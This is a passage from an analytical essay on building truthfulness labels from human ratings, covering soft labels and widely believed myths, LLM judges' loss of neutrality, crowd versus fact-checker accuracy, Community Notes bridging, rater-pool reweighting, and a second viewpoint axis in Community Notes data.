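| Question for raters | Items | Raters | Best system's error | Error when always guessing the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How sarcastic is this response? | 7,036 | 872 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Is this reply ironic? | 18,778 | 506 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
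| Do these two questions mean the same? | 500 | 4 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Does this statement follow from that text? | 500 | 4 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

The large gains came from the two datasets with only four raters, who each judged nearly every item and explained their answers in writing. The leading systems used those explanations, which few rating projects collect. On the dataset with 506 raters, only the winning system did significantly better than guessing the most common answer.

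The three best systems overall predicted each rater's answers first and built the soft labels from those predictions, which supports Davani and colleagues' approach. Examples of a rater's past answers greatly improved the overall winner's predictions, while age, gender and other personal details barely helped, although another team found nationality and ethnicity helpful. All the raters in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not measure how well a system predicts the answers of new raters.

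### When most raters believe a myth

Raters in these experiments never judged whether a claim about the world was true. They labelled hate speech and toxicity, which concern offence, and emotion, irony and sarcasm, which concern how people read a text. Even in the two datasets closest to factual work, they judged whether sentences match or follow from each other.

Suppose 70% of raters believe that humans typically use only 10% of their brains. The soft label gives this claim a 70% probability of being true, and cross-entropy trains the model to give the same probability. That figure matches the share of raters who believe the claim, but it is almost certainly false that humans use so little of their brains. Given 100 myths with the same support, the model would assign each a 70% probability of being true, even though all of them are false.

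The soft label, which is the share of raters who call a claim true, differs from the probability that the claim is true even when raters have no misconception in common. Suppose true and false claims are equally common and independent raters are each right 60% of the time. The soft label is 70% whether 7 out of 10 raters or 70 out of 100 call a claim true. With 10 raters, the odds in the claim's favour are 1.5⁷⁻³, or about 5 to 1, a probability of 84%. With 100, they are 1.5⁷⁰⁻³⁰, or about 11 million to 1.

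Stinson and colleagues adjusted their probabilities against claims already known to be true or false. Adjusting soft labels the same way would correct them only on average, so the label for the brain myth would still be far too high.

Kucharski's *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* illustrates the difference with a competition to guess the weight of an ox. The average guess was 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198. The crowd's accuracy could be checked because the ox could be weighed. If one reader finds gratitude in a sentence and two find approval, there is no comparable measurement, and the spread of answers may be the best description available. The brain claim is like the ox's weight, so its label should depend on the evidence, however many people believe the claim.

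### Reporting a dispute as a dispute

Supporters of keeping disagreement can accept this and still object to discarding the ratings. Some disagreements disappear if the developer divides an ambiguous claim into precise ones. The claim about Mount Everest, for example, becomes two claims, each with its own label. The brain myth is already precise, so dividing it would not help.

For such claims, the developer can record the split as a fact about what people believe, for example that 70% of these raters believe the myth. A rater-specific model can also predict who believes it. This information would help a chatbot anticipate misunderstandings. But the training data then needs separate entries for belief and truth, and the ratings supply only the belief entries.

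When the evidence is unsettled, the developer can train the model to answer that it is. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models do this, using about 900 questions from ten datasets. Most concerned morals, customs, tastes, policy or the reading of a text. Two datasets were closer to questions of fact. One covered unsolved problems, such as whether parallel universes exist, and the other covered questions with conflicting evidence online, such as whether Adam and Eve were real historical figures.

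Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, first answered the questions and could call a question debatable. Each model then judged two short answers that another copy of the same model had written, one for each side, and could declare a tie. In a separate test, the models scored each answer alone from 0 to 10, and equal scores counted as neutral.

The models mostly gave neutral answers, at least when the prompt offered neutrality as an option, but they usually picked a side when they judged two answers against each other. On the unsolved problems, the share of neutral responses was 78 to 95 percentage points lower in judging than in answering, so no judge declared a tie on more than 22% of the problems. When the judges scored each answer separately, the drop was 47 to 72 points. Three rounds of debate between two copies of a model did not restore neutrality either. How often a judge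 declared a tie depended almost entirely on the judge. Claude 3.5 Haiku did so in 8% to 11% of debates and Llama 3.1 8B in 62% to 65%, whichever models were debating.

This matters for training because developers use such judges in place of human raters. Radharapu and colleagues report that judges tended to default to "no" on questions where scientific results were mixed, such as whether cranberry juice helps prevent urinary infections. A reward model trained on those verdicts could learn "no" as the right answer. But the experiment does not show that judges would mark down a balanced answer, because the judges never compared one with a one-sided answer. They also considered reasoning and presentation, so some may have chosen the better essay without taking a view on the question. All five models are now old, and newer judges may behave differently.

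Radharapu and colleagues acknowledge that neutrality is not always the right target. They note that people may disagree about whether the question of Adam and Eve is open. A 70/30 split over cranberry juice may reflect mixed trial results, while the same split over the brain myth reflects a common mistake. Someone therefore has to examine the evidence before the developer trains a model to call either question disputed.

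## Expert verdicts, and how well lay agreement matches them

The case for expert labels is that one informed person can be right when most raters are wrong. For example, a doctor who has read the clinical trials on whether cranberry juice prevents infections can judge the question better than most raters, and the juice's effect does not depend on how many people believe in it. Majority vote and peer prediction can both lose what the doctor knows, but an expert label needs only the evidence and someone who can interpret it.

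### The case against requiring consensus

The European Fact-Checking Standards Network, which certifies fact-checking organisations, applies this argument to Community Notes. Mündges (2026) sets out its position in *Community Notes Alone Won't Beat Disinformation*, writing that "facts do not require a consensus vote to be accurate". He argues that requiring opponents to agree lets partisans suppress a true note because it helps the other side, as camp Q could do with item A in the earlier example.

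The network would give certified fact-checkers a "fast lane", so that their notes appear at once or at least get priority. Mündges adds that notes on X linking to fact-checking articles are twice as likely to win agreement from both sides. That suggests both sides accept professional fact-checking more often than its critics suppose, although contributors may also find fact-checks more easily for claims that are simple to refute.

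Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, argues that experts are also better at choosing what to check. On a typical day it has more than 200,000 claims to choose from. Its software reduces these to about 30, and another model estimates how much harm each could do. That depends on whether the claim would leave people with a false belief, whether enough people would accept it, and whether they could act on it. Community Notes has no such step. X used to ask contributors how much harm a post might cause, but dropped the question in 2024. A developer who can afford expert labels for only a few items could reasonably choose them by estimated harm.

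Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's content policies. Meta asked it which countries to leave out when extending its notes programme beyond the United States. The Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026) explains that the programme assumes diverse, independent contributors who rate in good faith. That assumption may fail where somebody can coordinate large numbers of accounts, and consensus is then no longer a guide to accuracy.

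Bridging can also fail when contributors are honest. The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match* describes a scenario from the Board's opinion in which a country's main groups oppose each other but share a prejudice against a minority. A harmful note about the minority can then win support from both sides. Bridging cannot detect an error that both sides share, and in this scenario the minority is too small to block the note.

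The Board took no position on whether Meta should keep paying professional fact-checkers, which the company stopped doing in the United States in 2025. Mündges's network and Full Fact do take a position, and both represent people whose work depends partly on such contracts. Their main argument, that a vote cannot make a claim true, is sound whatever their interests. The same applies to a fact-checker's verdict, so the case for expert labels also depends on how reliable the experts are.

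### How often fact-checkers agree

One test of reliability is whether experts working separately reach the same verdict. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, hired three freelance fact-checkers with more than 2,000 hours of logged experience between them. Each researched the same 207 news articles online and marked each one true, misleading, false or "can't tell".

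All three gave the same verdict on 49.3% of the articles, two of the three agreed on 42.0%, and all three differed on 8.7%. Two of them picked at random would therefore agree on about 63% of the articles (49.3% plus a third of 42.0%). Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters, was 0.38. That is close to the figure for raters choosing between chatbot answers in HelpSteer2, though the two tasks are too different for a strict comparison.

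Some of these splits were only between "misleading" and "false". The fact-checkers also scored each article on seven scales related to accuracy, which Allen and colleagues averaged into one rating. The average correlation between fact-checkers' ratings was 0.62, where 1 would mean that the ratings rose and fell exactly together. The correlation was lower for political articles (0.56), where a developer would most want an arbiter, than for non-political ones (0.69).

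The fact-checkers discussed an initial batch of 20 articles, and Allen and colleagues found that they had reasons for their differences, so carelessness does not seem to be the cause. A second panel, of four experienced journalists, agreed only slightly more, at 0.67. Allen and colleagues also cite a correlation of 0.66 between the ratings of the American organisations PolitiFact and FactCheck.org, and a study of well-known fact-checkers that found agreement as low as 0.47. They warn against training a model on one fact-checker's ratings as ground truth. A developer who collects several expert verdicts per item needs a rule for combining them, just as for lay ratings.

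Experts also make mistakes when they write test questions with supposedly fixed answers, as the setter of the 1982 SAT puzzle about rolling circles did. Selecting for difficulty can make such errors more common in a test. Suppose experts write 10,000 questions, the answer key is wrong for 2% of them, and a model answers 90% of the questions correctly. If the compilers keep only the questions on which the model's answer differs from the key, they retain 980 of the 9,800 questions with a correct key and at least 180 of the 200 with a wrong key, because the model's correct answers count as errors there. The share of wrong keys rises from 2% to about 16%. Humanity's Last Exam selected questions in a similar way, so the key for a test like that needs closer checking than an ordinary one.

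### Small crowds and fact-checkers

Allen and colleagues tested whether untrained people could reproduce the fact-checkers' ratings. Facebook supplied the articles, favouring ones that covered civic or health topics, that its models predicted were misleading, or that many people had shared. The researchers recruited 1,128 Americans from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks. Each rated 20 articles from only the headline and the opening sentence or so. Half the participants also saw which site had published each article.

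The researchers then simulated small crowds with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and averaged their ratings. When people could see the publisher, the average rating from a crowd of eight correlated at 0.58 with the average rating from the three fact-checkers, which was not significantly below the correlation of 0.62 between fact-checkers. With a crowd of 22, the correlation rose to 0.66, significantly above the correlation between fact-checkers.

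Those two figures are not quite comparable, because an average of three fact-checkers contains less individual error than one fact-checker's rating and is easier to match. If the three are statistically interchangeable, the correlation of any rater with their average equals that rater's correlation with one of them, divided by

√((1 + 2 × 0.62) / 3) = 0.86.

A fourth fact-checker of the same quality would therefore score 0.62 / 0.86, or about 0.72, compared with 0.66 for the crowd. The four journalists' average rating correlated at 0.81 with the average of the original three fact-checkers. So a crowd of 22 was probably a little worse than one additional professional and clearly worse than a second panel of professionals. The crowd's result was still impressive for people who had done no research.

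A developer has to choose a cutoff to turn the crowd's average rating into a label. Allen and colleagues first measured, without fixing a cutoff, how well the ratings separated the articles that most fact-checkers called true from all the others. Given one article of each kind, a crowd of 26 that could see the publisher rated the true one higher 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This measure is called the area under the curve, or AUC. It was 90% to 92% on the 102 articles where the fact-checkers were unanimous, and 74% to 78% on the other 105. With a cutoff, the crowd labelled 82.6% of the first group correctly and 74.2% of the second.

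Each crowd rating took about 36 seconds, and Allen and colleagues put the cost of a ten-person crowd at about $0.90 per article. The labels that Niwa and colleagues made cost more, at $7.50 per claim, partly because their annotators also left a passage of evidence that anyone can check, whereas a crowd's average rating comes with no reasons.

### Crowds judging fresh news

Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021), in *Moderating with the Mob*, reached a more sceptical conclusion. They collected 12,883 ratings of 135 popular news stories from ordinary Americans within 72 hours of publication, and had professional fact-checkers judge the same stories in that period. A story counted as false if most of the fact-checkers judged it false. Sanderson and Tucker (2021), two members of the team, report in *A Modest Ox* that an individual fact-checker agreed with the most common verdict of the others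 72.8% of the time. The most common answer in a crowd matched the fact-checkers' less than 63% of the time, even when the crowd was politically balanced. Crowds of people with high political knowledge did so 64% of the time.

Some machine learning models that took the crowd's ratings as inputs did better. The best two matched the fact-checkers 68% of the time, close to the professionals' 69.4% on the stories in that test. One used crowds of 25 ordinary people, and the other used ten people with high political knowledge. Most of the other models did no better than a simple vote.

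The two experiments differed in several ways:

| | Allen and colleagues | Godel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 207 from Facebook, from mainstream and low-quality sites | 135 popular stories from low-quality sites |
| Age when rated | Often months or years | At most 72 hours |
| What lay raters saw | Headline and opening | Full article |
| Simple rule for combining ratings | Average of graded ratings | Most common answer |
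| Crowd's accuracy under that rule | 74% to 83% | Below 63% |

Sanderson and Tucker emphasise the first three rows. In preliminary work, they found that people judge stories from mainstream sites more accurately than stories from low-quality ones. Many claims in Allen's set were old enough for the truth to be well established, so raters may already have heard it, but Godel's raters mostly could not have. Reading the full article also affects people's judgments, because a dubious story can contain persuasive detail.

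The rule for combining judgments, in the fourth row, may also matter. Averaging graded judgments was more accurate than a majority vote in the experiment by Stinson and colleagues, so some of the gap in Godel's study could come from the rule rather than the crowd.

Much of the remaining conflict comes from the standard of comparison. Godel's team compared how well the crowd and a single fact-checker each agreed with the other fact-checkers, and the crowd did worse. By the estimate above, Allen's crowd also does slightly worse on that kind of comparison, so the two studies agree more than their abstracts suggest. A crowd's ratings predict fact-checkers' verdicts fairly well, but usually less well than another fact-checker's ratings would, and the gap grows when the news is fresh and comes from sites that try to deceive. *Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale*, a review of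 this research, reports strong correlations between crowds and fact-checkers across many study designs and groups of participants.

### When lay raters look for evidence

Allen and colleagues suggest that lay raters might do better if they read the whole article or researched the claim, though each rating would take longer. Community Notes contributors usually cite a source, so they already do some research. In *Crowdsourced Fact-Checking at Twitter*, Saeed, Traub and colleagues (2022) compared the work of Birdwatch contributors on 11,900 tweets with that of expert fact-checkers. The contributors were faster and could cover more, but they chose different posts to check and relied on different sources.

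Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Crowd*, compared the sources that human contributors and language models cited in notes on health. The contributors more often cited news media, social media and general health sites, while the models more often cited health agencies. GPT-4.1 judged the evidence and chose that found by another OpenAI model, o3, for 66% of posts and the contributors' for 22%. A model judge may favour the kinds of source that models choose, so this result is weak evidence that the contributors searched badly.

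Neither study had the same people judge the same claims with and without a search, so they don't show how much searching improves a rater's accuracy. Searching could even widen disagreement if each side consults its own media.

### Are the published notes accurate?

Researchers can also check whether notes that contributors rated helpful are true. In the best-known check, a team led by the University of California San Diego drew a random sample of 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines from the year after December 2022 (CIDRAP, *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*). The reviewers, who included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, judged 97% of the notes entirely accurate, 2% partly accurate and 0.5%, a single note, inaccurate, according to ASCP's *Community Notes On X Debunk COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation, Study Finds* (2024).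 Of the sources the notes cited, 49% had high credibility, 44% moderate and 7% low.

Allowing only for sampling error, the 205 notes imply that the true share of entirely accurate notes is between roughly 94% and 99%. This strongly supports the claim by Baxter and colleagues that notes supported by raters on both sides of the divide tend to be accurate. But these notes all cover one subject, with a large medical literature for contributors to cite and reviewers to consult. Notes about a disputed election or a war might be accurate less often.

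Wu and colleagues used a stricter test and got a much lower figure. For 634 health notes rated Helpful and 634 rated Not Helpful, they used GPT-4.1 to judge whether each note's sources were relevant to the post, and then whether the note represented them accurately.

| Share of notes that passed | Rated Helpful | Rated Not Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant sources | 89.3% | 71.5% |
| Relevant sources, accurately represented | 75.2% | 44.3% |

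One in four of the notes that contributors had rated helpful therefore failed. One of these responded to a post claiming that the American Heart Association had blamed vaccines for irreversible heart disease in 90% of vaccinated people. The note linked to an association page about heart disease in general that did not mention vaccines. Among the Helpful notes, 89 cited relevant sources but misrepresented them. Two human experts reviewed these and found distorted details, overgeneralisations and claims that the sources did not support.

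The two results are compatible because they measure different things. The vaccine reviewers judged whether a note was true, while Wu's test checked whether its sources supported it. A note can be true but badly sourced. For example, the claim about 90% of vaccinated people is false regardless of which page the note links to. GPT-4.1 will also have made some mistakes, and the human experts reviewed only some of its rejections.

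Wu and colleagues conclude that raters often reward fluent writing over factual rigour. They may be right, but raters who already knew the post was false could have approved an accurate note without opening the link. The audit gives developers reason to check the sources in notes before using them in training data as evidence for the notes' claims. This matters less to a developer who only needs to know whether the post was misleading.

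### Right when published, but seldom published

All these figures measure precision, the share of published notes that are correct. Precision can be high even when recall, the share of false claims that receive a published note, is low. Suppose a platform carries 1,000 false posts and 1,000 true ones, and publishes notes on 150 posts, 146 of them false. Its precision is 97%, but its recall is only 14.6%. Of the 1,850 posts without a note, 854 are false, or 46%, so a missing note is hardly any evidence that a post is true.

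The available estimates of recall on X are low. Full Fact cites a study by Maldita.es, a Spanish fact-checking organisation, which found visible notes on fewer than 15% of posts with disinformation about the most recent European elections. Another count found helpful notes on 29% of checkable posts during the 2024 US election. Recall can be low even when contributors write good notes. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined misinformation about the US election and reported that X never displayed 74% of the accurate notes.

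Such figures are uncertain, because estimating recall requires a list of false claims, and fact-checkers usually write the list. Saeed and colleagues found that contributors and experts choose different things to check, so a list drawn from either group's work would leave out much of what the other catches. Full Fact's 30 claims out of 200,000 suggest that professionals can examine only a small fraction of claims, although many of the rest were presumably true or trivial.

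Mündges compares the 900 notes that Meta published in the first six months of its US programme with the about 35 million Facebook posts that it labelled in the European Union over a similar period, using professional fact-checks. The comparison exaggerates the experts' output because it counts notes in one case and posts in the other, and one fact-check can apply to many copies of a claim. But it does show that a platform can apply a few expert verdicts to many posts by matching them to repeated claims. A developer could likewise apply an expert label to the many rewordings of one myth.

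Fact-checkers mostly want both professional fact-checking and Community Notes. For *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 fact-checkers from organisations working in 41 countries. The interviews took place between May and September 2025. One fact-checker called Community Notes "a good idea that has been badly implemented". Many valued the notes for covering local stories and new rumours that professionals would miss, and some used them to find claims worth investigating. They also complained that notes appear too slowly, that readers cannot tell what standards the anonymous contributors follow, and that requiring consensus often blocks notes on polarised subjects.

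They proposed that contributors handle claims anyone can verify, such as an old photograph presented as new, and that professionals investigate those that are contested, technical or potentially harmful. Bozkurt and colleagues point out that the move towards notes affects fact-checkers' authority and future relevance, so their preference for leaving the hard cases to professionals is unsurprising. *Community moderation and the new epistemology of fact checking on social media* (Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) also concludes that community efforts cannot replace professionals. But the hard cases include the political claims on which Allen's fact-checkers agreed least, so sending a claim to an expert does not guarantee a reliable label.

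### Testing a crowd against experts whom people distrust

Most of the evidence in this section measures lay raters by how often they agree with experts, so anyone who doubts the experts can reject the measurement. Allen and colleagues cite a survey in which half of Americans considered fact-checkers biased. If those Americans are right, a crowd could score well by sharing the fact-checkers' bias.

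Suppose the experts are right about 90% of claims. One crowd is right about 95% and makes its mistakes independently of theirs. It agrees with the experts when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86% of claims. Another crowd knows nothing and copies the experts' published verdicts, so it agrees with them on 100% of claims but is right about only 90%. Ranking crowds by agreement with the experts therefore puts the copiers first, and no crowd could use this measure to show that it was more accurate than the experts. The problem also arises in practice. Full Fact reports that one in 27 proposed Community Notes links to a fact-checker, so agreement between contributors and fact-checkers is not always independent evidence.

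In Allen's data, Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did, even on non-political articles. The Democrats in this sample may have judged news more accurately, or they may have shared the fact-checkers' outlook, and we cannot tell which from the ratings alone. The researchers chose not to pay participants for matching the fact-checkers because doing so would have exposed the crowd to the accusations of bias that fact-checkers face.

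In both parties, people who knew more about politics or scored higher on a test of analytical thinking agreed more with the fact-checkers. This gives some reason to trust the fact-checkers, because if their verdicts were mainly partisan, we would expect better-informed Republicans to spot the slant more quickly and agree less. The result does not rule out a bias that educated people in both parties share.

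Stronger tests do not assume the experts are right. The cleanest test uses claims that later events settle. A researcher could repeat Godel's experiment, collect verdicts from crowds and fact-checkers within 72 hours, and score both groups a year later against what turned out to be true. This would also test the fact-checkers, and it could show that a crowd is more accurate than they are. Like prediction markets, this method cannot settle long-running disputes such as the one over minimum wages.

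Checking against primary records avoids the wait. Anyone in either camp can compare a quotation with the recording, or a claimed ambulance fee with the regulation. Wu's audit partly worked this way, since a reader who distrusts GPT-4.1 can open the note's link and compare. Records are less useful when people disagree about what to infer from them, such as whether an election was fair. People may also disagree about which records to trust. For example, a critic of the Japanese government might object to Niwa's list of approved sources.

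A third option is to recruit experts whom opposing camps trust and test the crowd only on items where those experts agree. Neither side could then dismiss the answer key as the other side's opinion, though the experts could still share a mistake. This applies bridging to experts, and it too leaves contested items without a label. Allen's three fact-checkers, who were not chosen for opposing politics, were unanimous on only about half of the articles, and experts from rival camps would probably agree on fewer. The crowd's AUC fell from at least 90% on the unanimous articles to at most 78% on the rest, where a mismatch could be either the crowd's mistake or the fact-checkers', and there is no way to tell which from the fact-checkers' votes.

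## Who the raters are, and which disagreements the model can represent

A crowd can agree with fact-checkers because it shares their outlook, and any pool's labels depend in the same way on who joined it. Recruiting more people of the same kind doesn't help. Suppose a website attracts four members of camp P for every member of camp Q, but the developer wants to know how much support a claim has in a population where the camps are equal. Everyone in P endorses item A and everyone in Q rejects it, so the right figure for A is 50%, while the pool will report about 80%. With n raters, the typical error is

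√(bias² + random error²) = √(0.30² + 0.8 × 0.2 / n).

The total error is 30.3 percentage points with 100 raters and 30.0 with 10,000. The random error falls from 4 points to 0.4, but the bias stays at 30, so the larger pool mainly makes the developer more confident in the wrong figure.

### Reweighting the pool

Survey researchers correct a lopsided sample by giving each member of a group the weight

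w = (group's share of the population) / (group's share of the pool).

In the running example, each of the 80 members of P gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each of the 20 members of Q gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Item A's 80 endorsements then count as 50 out of a total weight of 100, so its support falls from 80% to 50%. Item B's 64 endorsements from P count as 40 and its 16 from Q also count as 40, so its support stays at 80%. The note intercept in Community Notes had a similar effect in the earlier calculation.

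Reweighting reduces precision somewhat, because 20 of the 100 raters now account for half of the result. By a standard approximation, (Σw)² / Σw², the 100 weighted raters give about as much precision as 64 unweighted ones.

To use the formula, a developer must know which group each rater belongs to and how large each group is in the population. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, take the population figures from official statistics or surveys, and note that researchers may have to ask raters which groups they belong to. A census does not give the size of a camp that an algorithm has inferred from ratings. The method also assumes that the members of Q who joined the pool judge claims the same way as those who did not, which is doubtful when people volunteer. If nobody from a group joined, there are no ratings from that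 group to reweight.

Eckman and colleagues tested the method on 3,000 tweets, using simulated raters. Half the simulated population was strict, meaning they readily called tweets offensive, and half was lenient. The researchers trained one set of models on a balanced pool of raters and another on a pool with two lenient raters for every strict one. They then corrected the unbalanced pool by counting each strict rater's label twice. The imbalance had barely affected the models' F1 scores, but it had made their predicted probabilities match the population's split less closely. Duplicating the labels fixed this. For hate speech, which was rarer, duplication had no clear benefit except on tweets that divided raters almost evenly. A developer with real raters has to guess which trait matters, whereas the researchers had built it into their simulation.

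Reweighting also leaves a myth in place if most of the chosen population believes it.

### What counts as a diverse pool

Demographic diversity is the easiest kind to specify. *DICES Dataset* (2023), a collection of chatbot conversations rated for safety, used 123 American raters from 12 groups, formed by crossing three age bands with four ethnic categories. All of them rated the same 350 conversations, so differences between groups cannot come from different material. But each group has only about ten people. Splitting the groups further by three political leanings would make 36 groups of three or four people, too few to say much about any group.

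For factual accuracy, a mixed crowd helps only if its members make different mistakes. If the right answer is 100, averaging a group that guesses 80 on average with one that guesses 120 can give exactly 100, but averaging groups that guess 120 and 130 cannot. *Demographically diverse crowds are typically not much wiser than homogeneous crowds* (De Oliveira and Nisbett, 2018) studied numerical judgments like these and found little gain from demographic variety. A small mixed crowd does better only if people's social identity predicts their judgments at least moderately well.

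Variety in how people think may matter more. *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* found that crowds combining intuitive and analytical judgments beat purely analytical crowds, even in an experiment where the analytical judgments were individually more accurate. This is probably because intuitive and analytical judges made less similar errors.

Balancing the pool of raters politically addresses partisan loyalty more directly. Allen and colleagues balanced their simulated crowds, but a pool can lean heavily to one side if nobody balances it. *Everyone's Voice Matters* (2023) reports that 63% of the raters who judged one collection of posts for offensiveness were liberal and 20% were conservative. A conservative's rating would need about three times the weight of a liberal's to give the two groups equal influence.

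Selecting raters for expertise can undo political balance. *A Survey on the Role of Crowds in Combating Online Misinformation* (2023) cites a finding that Democrats, men, people aged 26 to 30 and the better educated were more likely to agree with experts on climate science. A developer who kept only the raters who agreed most with those experts would probably end up with a larger share of Democrats and men.

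### Do group differences extend to facts?

The composition of a rater pool matters more when groups rate more differently. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) compared how people labelled social media posts about US elections. It measured the association between raters' groups and their labels using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). For the label "speculation", V was 0.27 for ideology and 0.17 for party. For "conspiracy", V was only 0.07 for party, and the groups did not differ notably in their use of "satire".

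Calling a post speculation involves judging how well its claims are supported, so this result is more relevant to truthfulness than most findings about rater groups. But a speculative claim can turn out to be true, so we can't infer from the 0.27 how much ideology shifts a true/false label.

Most of the other evidence on rater groups concerns matters of interpretation. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) found that White raters' agreement with the final labels for a text's sentiment averaged 0.42, against 0.37 for Black raters. In *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), demographic details reduced the average error in predicting a person's ratings from 0.87 to 0.77, while a rater's ID did not help. Gordon and colleagues had found individual information more useful than group membership, but the raters in the 2023 study had labelled only about 20 examples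 each, perhaps too few for a model to learn anyone's habits.

Groups can also differ on questions with mostly fixed answers. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) found that the accuracy of 459 people answering reading-comprehension questions varied with their background. The paper attributes this to unequal education and opportunity, and suggests that people with graduate degrees did better partly because their jobs involve more reading.

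Groups of raters also differ on factual items, but the case for reweighting them doesn't automatically apply there. When raters judge what is offensive, an underrepresented group may have a perspective that the label would otherwise omit. On reading comprehension, the same group may just make more mistakes. If 80 raters are right 90% of the time and 20 are right 60% of the time, votes are right 84% of the time on average. Giving the two groups equal weight lowers that to 75%. For truthfulness labels, balancing groups is worthwhile only when their mistakes go in different directions.

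### A second axis in the Community Notes ratings

Community Notes defines diversity by how raters have rated notes in the past, so it can distinguish two members of the same party who judge notes differently. But X's model separates raters along only one axis.

That axis captures the main political divide. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, estimated the politics of X accounts from the members of parliament they followed. In all 13 countries they studied, the viewpoints inferred from ratings matched the main ideological divide, even after they accounted for trust in elites and institutions. In the United States, about 95% of the notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had the same sign on the axis, and about 95% of those on Democrats' posts had the opposite sign.

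People with the same left-right position can still disagree about something else. *Multidimensional political polarization in online social networks* (2023) describes two centrist communities on Twitter, only one of which was markedly hostile to elites. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos looked for a similar divide in the Community Notes ratings.

They used the ratings that X had made public by 14 June 2026. After they removed notes and raters with very few ratings, 212.9 million ratings remained, from 1.07 million raters on 2.33 million notes. They then refitted X's basic model with a second viewpoint factor for each rater and note:

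r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u1 × f_n1 + f_u2 × f_n2.

Rotating both axes together leaves every prediction unchanged, so the ratings alone do not determine the direction of the axes. Andreou and Sirivianos chose the rotation in which one axis accounts for as much of the variation between notes as possible. They interpreted this axis as left versus right because notes on immigration, elections and climate were the most polarised along it, while notes on cryptocurrency and scams were the least polarised.

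On the other axis, notes about Ukraine and COVID-19 lay furthest from neutral, while notes about immigration were close to it. The researchers interpret this axis as trust in institutions such as health agencies, mainstream news outlets and official statistics. That interpretation is based on the notes' topics, since nobody measured the raters' trust, and part of the axis may instead reflect differences between regions or languages. Active raters form two clusters on the political axis but spread continuously along the trust axis, so any division into trusting and distrusting camps needs an arbitrary cutoff.

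### Is the second axis real?

A model with more axes can always fit the data it is trained on at least as well as a model with fewer, so Andreou and Sirivianos also hid 2% of the ratings, which run from 0 to 1, and tested how well each version predicted them.

| Viewpoint axes | Typical error on hidden ratings |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3771 |
| One | 0.3085 |
| Two | 0.2899 |
| Three | 0.2892 |

The second axis improved prediction about a quarter as much as the first, and a third axis added almost nothing. This comparison used 55.7 million ratings from a July release, because X had by then replaced the June data with a smaller set. An earlier run on the June ratings used only two axes, and the second gave a similar gain.

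They also shuffled the rating values at random. The second axis still absorbed about half of the variation between notes, but it no longer improved prediction. The amount of variation a fitted axis absorbs is therefore poor evidence that the axis exists, and much weaker evidence than whether it improves prediction of the hidden ratings.

The second axis might only have reflected a note's subject. To check, the researchers estimated raters' positions without using any notes about COVID-19 or Ukraine, then held those positions fixed while predicting ratings on the two subjects. The typical error fell from 0.335 with one axis to 0.271 with two for COVID-19 notes, and from 0.352 to 0.282 for Ukraine notes. So a rater's judgments on unrelated subjects contain a second kind of information that helps predict how they will rate these notes. It is less clear that this information concerns trust, because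 the second axis in this test correlated weakly, and about equally, with both axes from the main analysis.

Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, argue against extra axes, pointing out that a single axis explains more than 83% of the variation in votes in the US Congress. They also argue that a typical rater has judged fewer than 1% of notes, so extra axes may fit noise and make every other estimate less stable, including the note's score.

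The comparison with Congress is weak because, as Andreou and Sirivianos note, strongly polarised parties can produce one-dimensional voting even when their members disagree on several issues. The argument about noise is better, and Goyal and colleagues' own results allow a partial test of it. They analysed 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election, mainly to study a method that gives some raters more weight, and repeated the analysis with two axes. Adding the second axis to the ordinary model reduced the average squared error on hidden ratings from 0.082 to 0.071, which supports Andreou and Sirivianos.

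They also measured how closely a note's score from a few ratings matched the score the same model gave it later. Their error figures convert to these correlations:

| Ratings used | One axis | Two axes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| 40 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 80 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 160 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The extra axis makes scores less stable until a note has about 80 ratings. The table compares each model's early scores with its own later ones, so it measures stability, not accuracy. The median note in the June data had 37 ratings, so the instability would affect a large share of notes. The second axis seems to be real, but a developer would do better to use it only where ratings are plentiful. According to its documentation, X uses one axis to avoid overfitting and expects to add more as the data grow.

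### What an extra axis does to a note

Andreou and Sirivianos then looked at the fifth of notes that divided raters least along political lines. Among those with at least 100 ratings, X had published 71.5% of the notes closest to neutral on the trust axis and 11.7% of those furthest from it. Without that minimum, the share fell from 45.8% for the closest notes to 2.7% for the furthest, partly because notes that split raters on trust attract fewer ratings.

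X would not publish these notes under its current rule even if it used a two-axis model, because their intercepts were low in that model too. Andreou and Sirivianos say that some of the notes may be less helpful on their merits.

To see why, suppose a note cites official statistics, and everyone who trusts institutions endorses it while everyone who distrusts them rejects it, whatever their party. As before, μ is 0.3, raters are at +1 or −1, and there are no penalties.

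If half of each party trusts institutions, the left and the right both give the note an average of 0.5. The one-axis model therefore gives it an intercept of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 and a political factor of zero. With a trust axis, the model has to satisfy

0.3 + i_n + f_n2 = 1 for trusting raters, and

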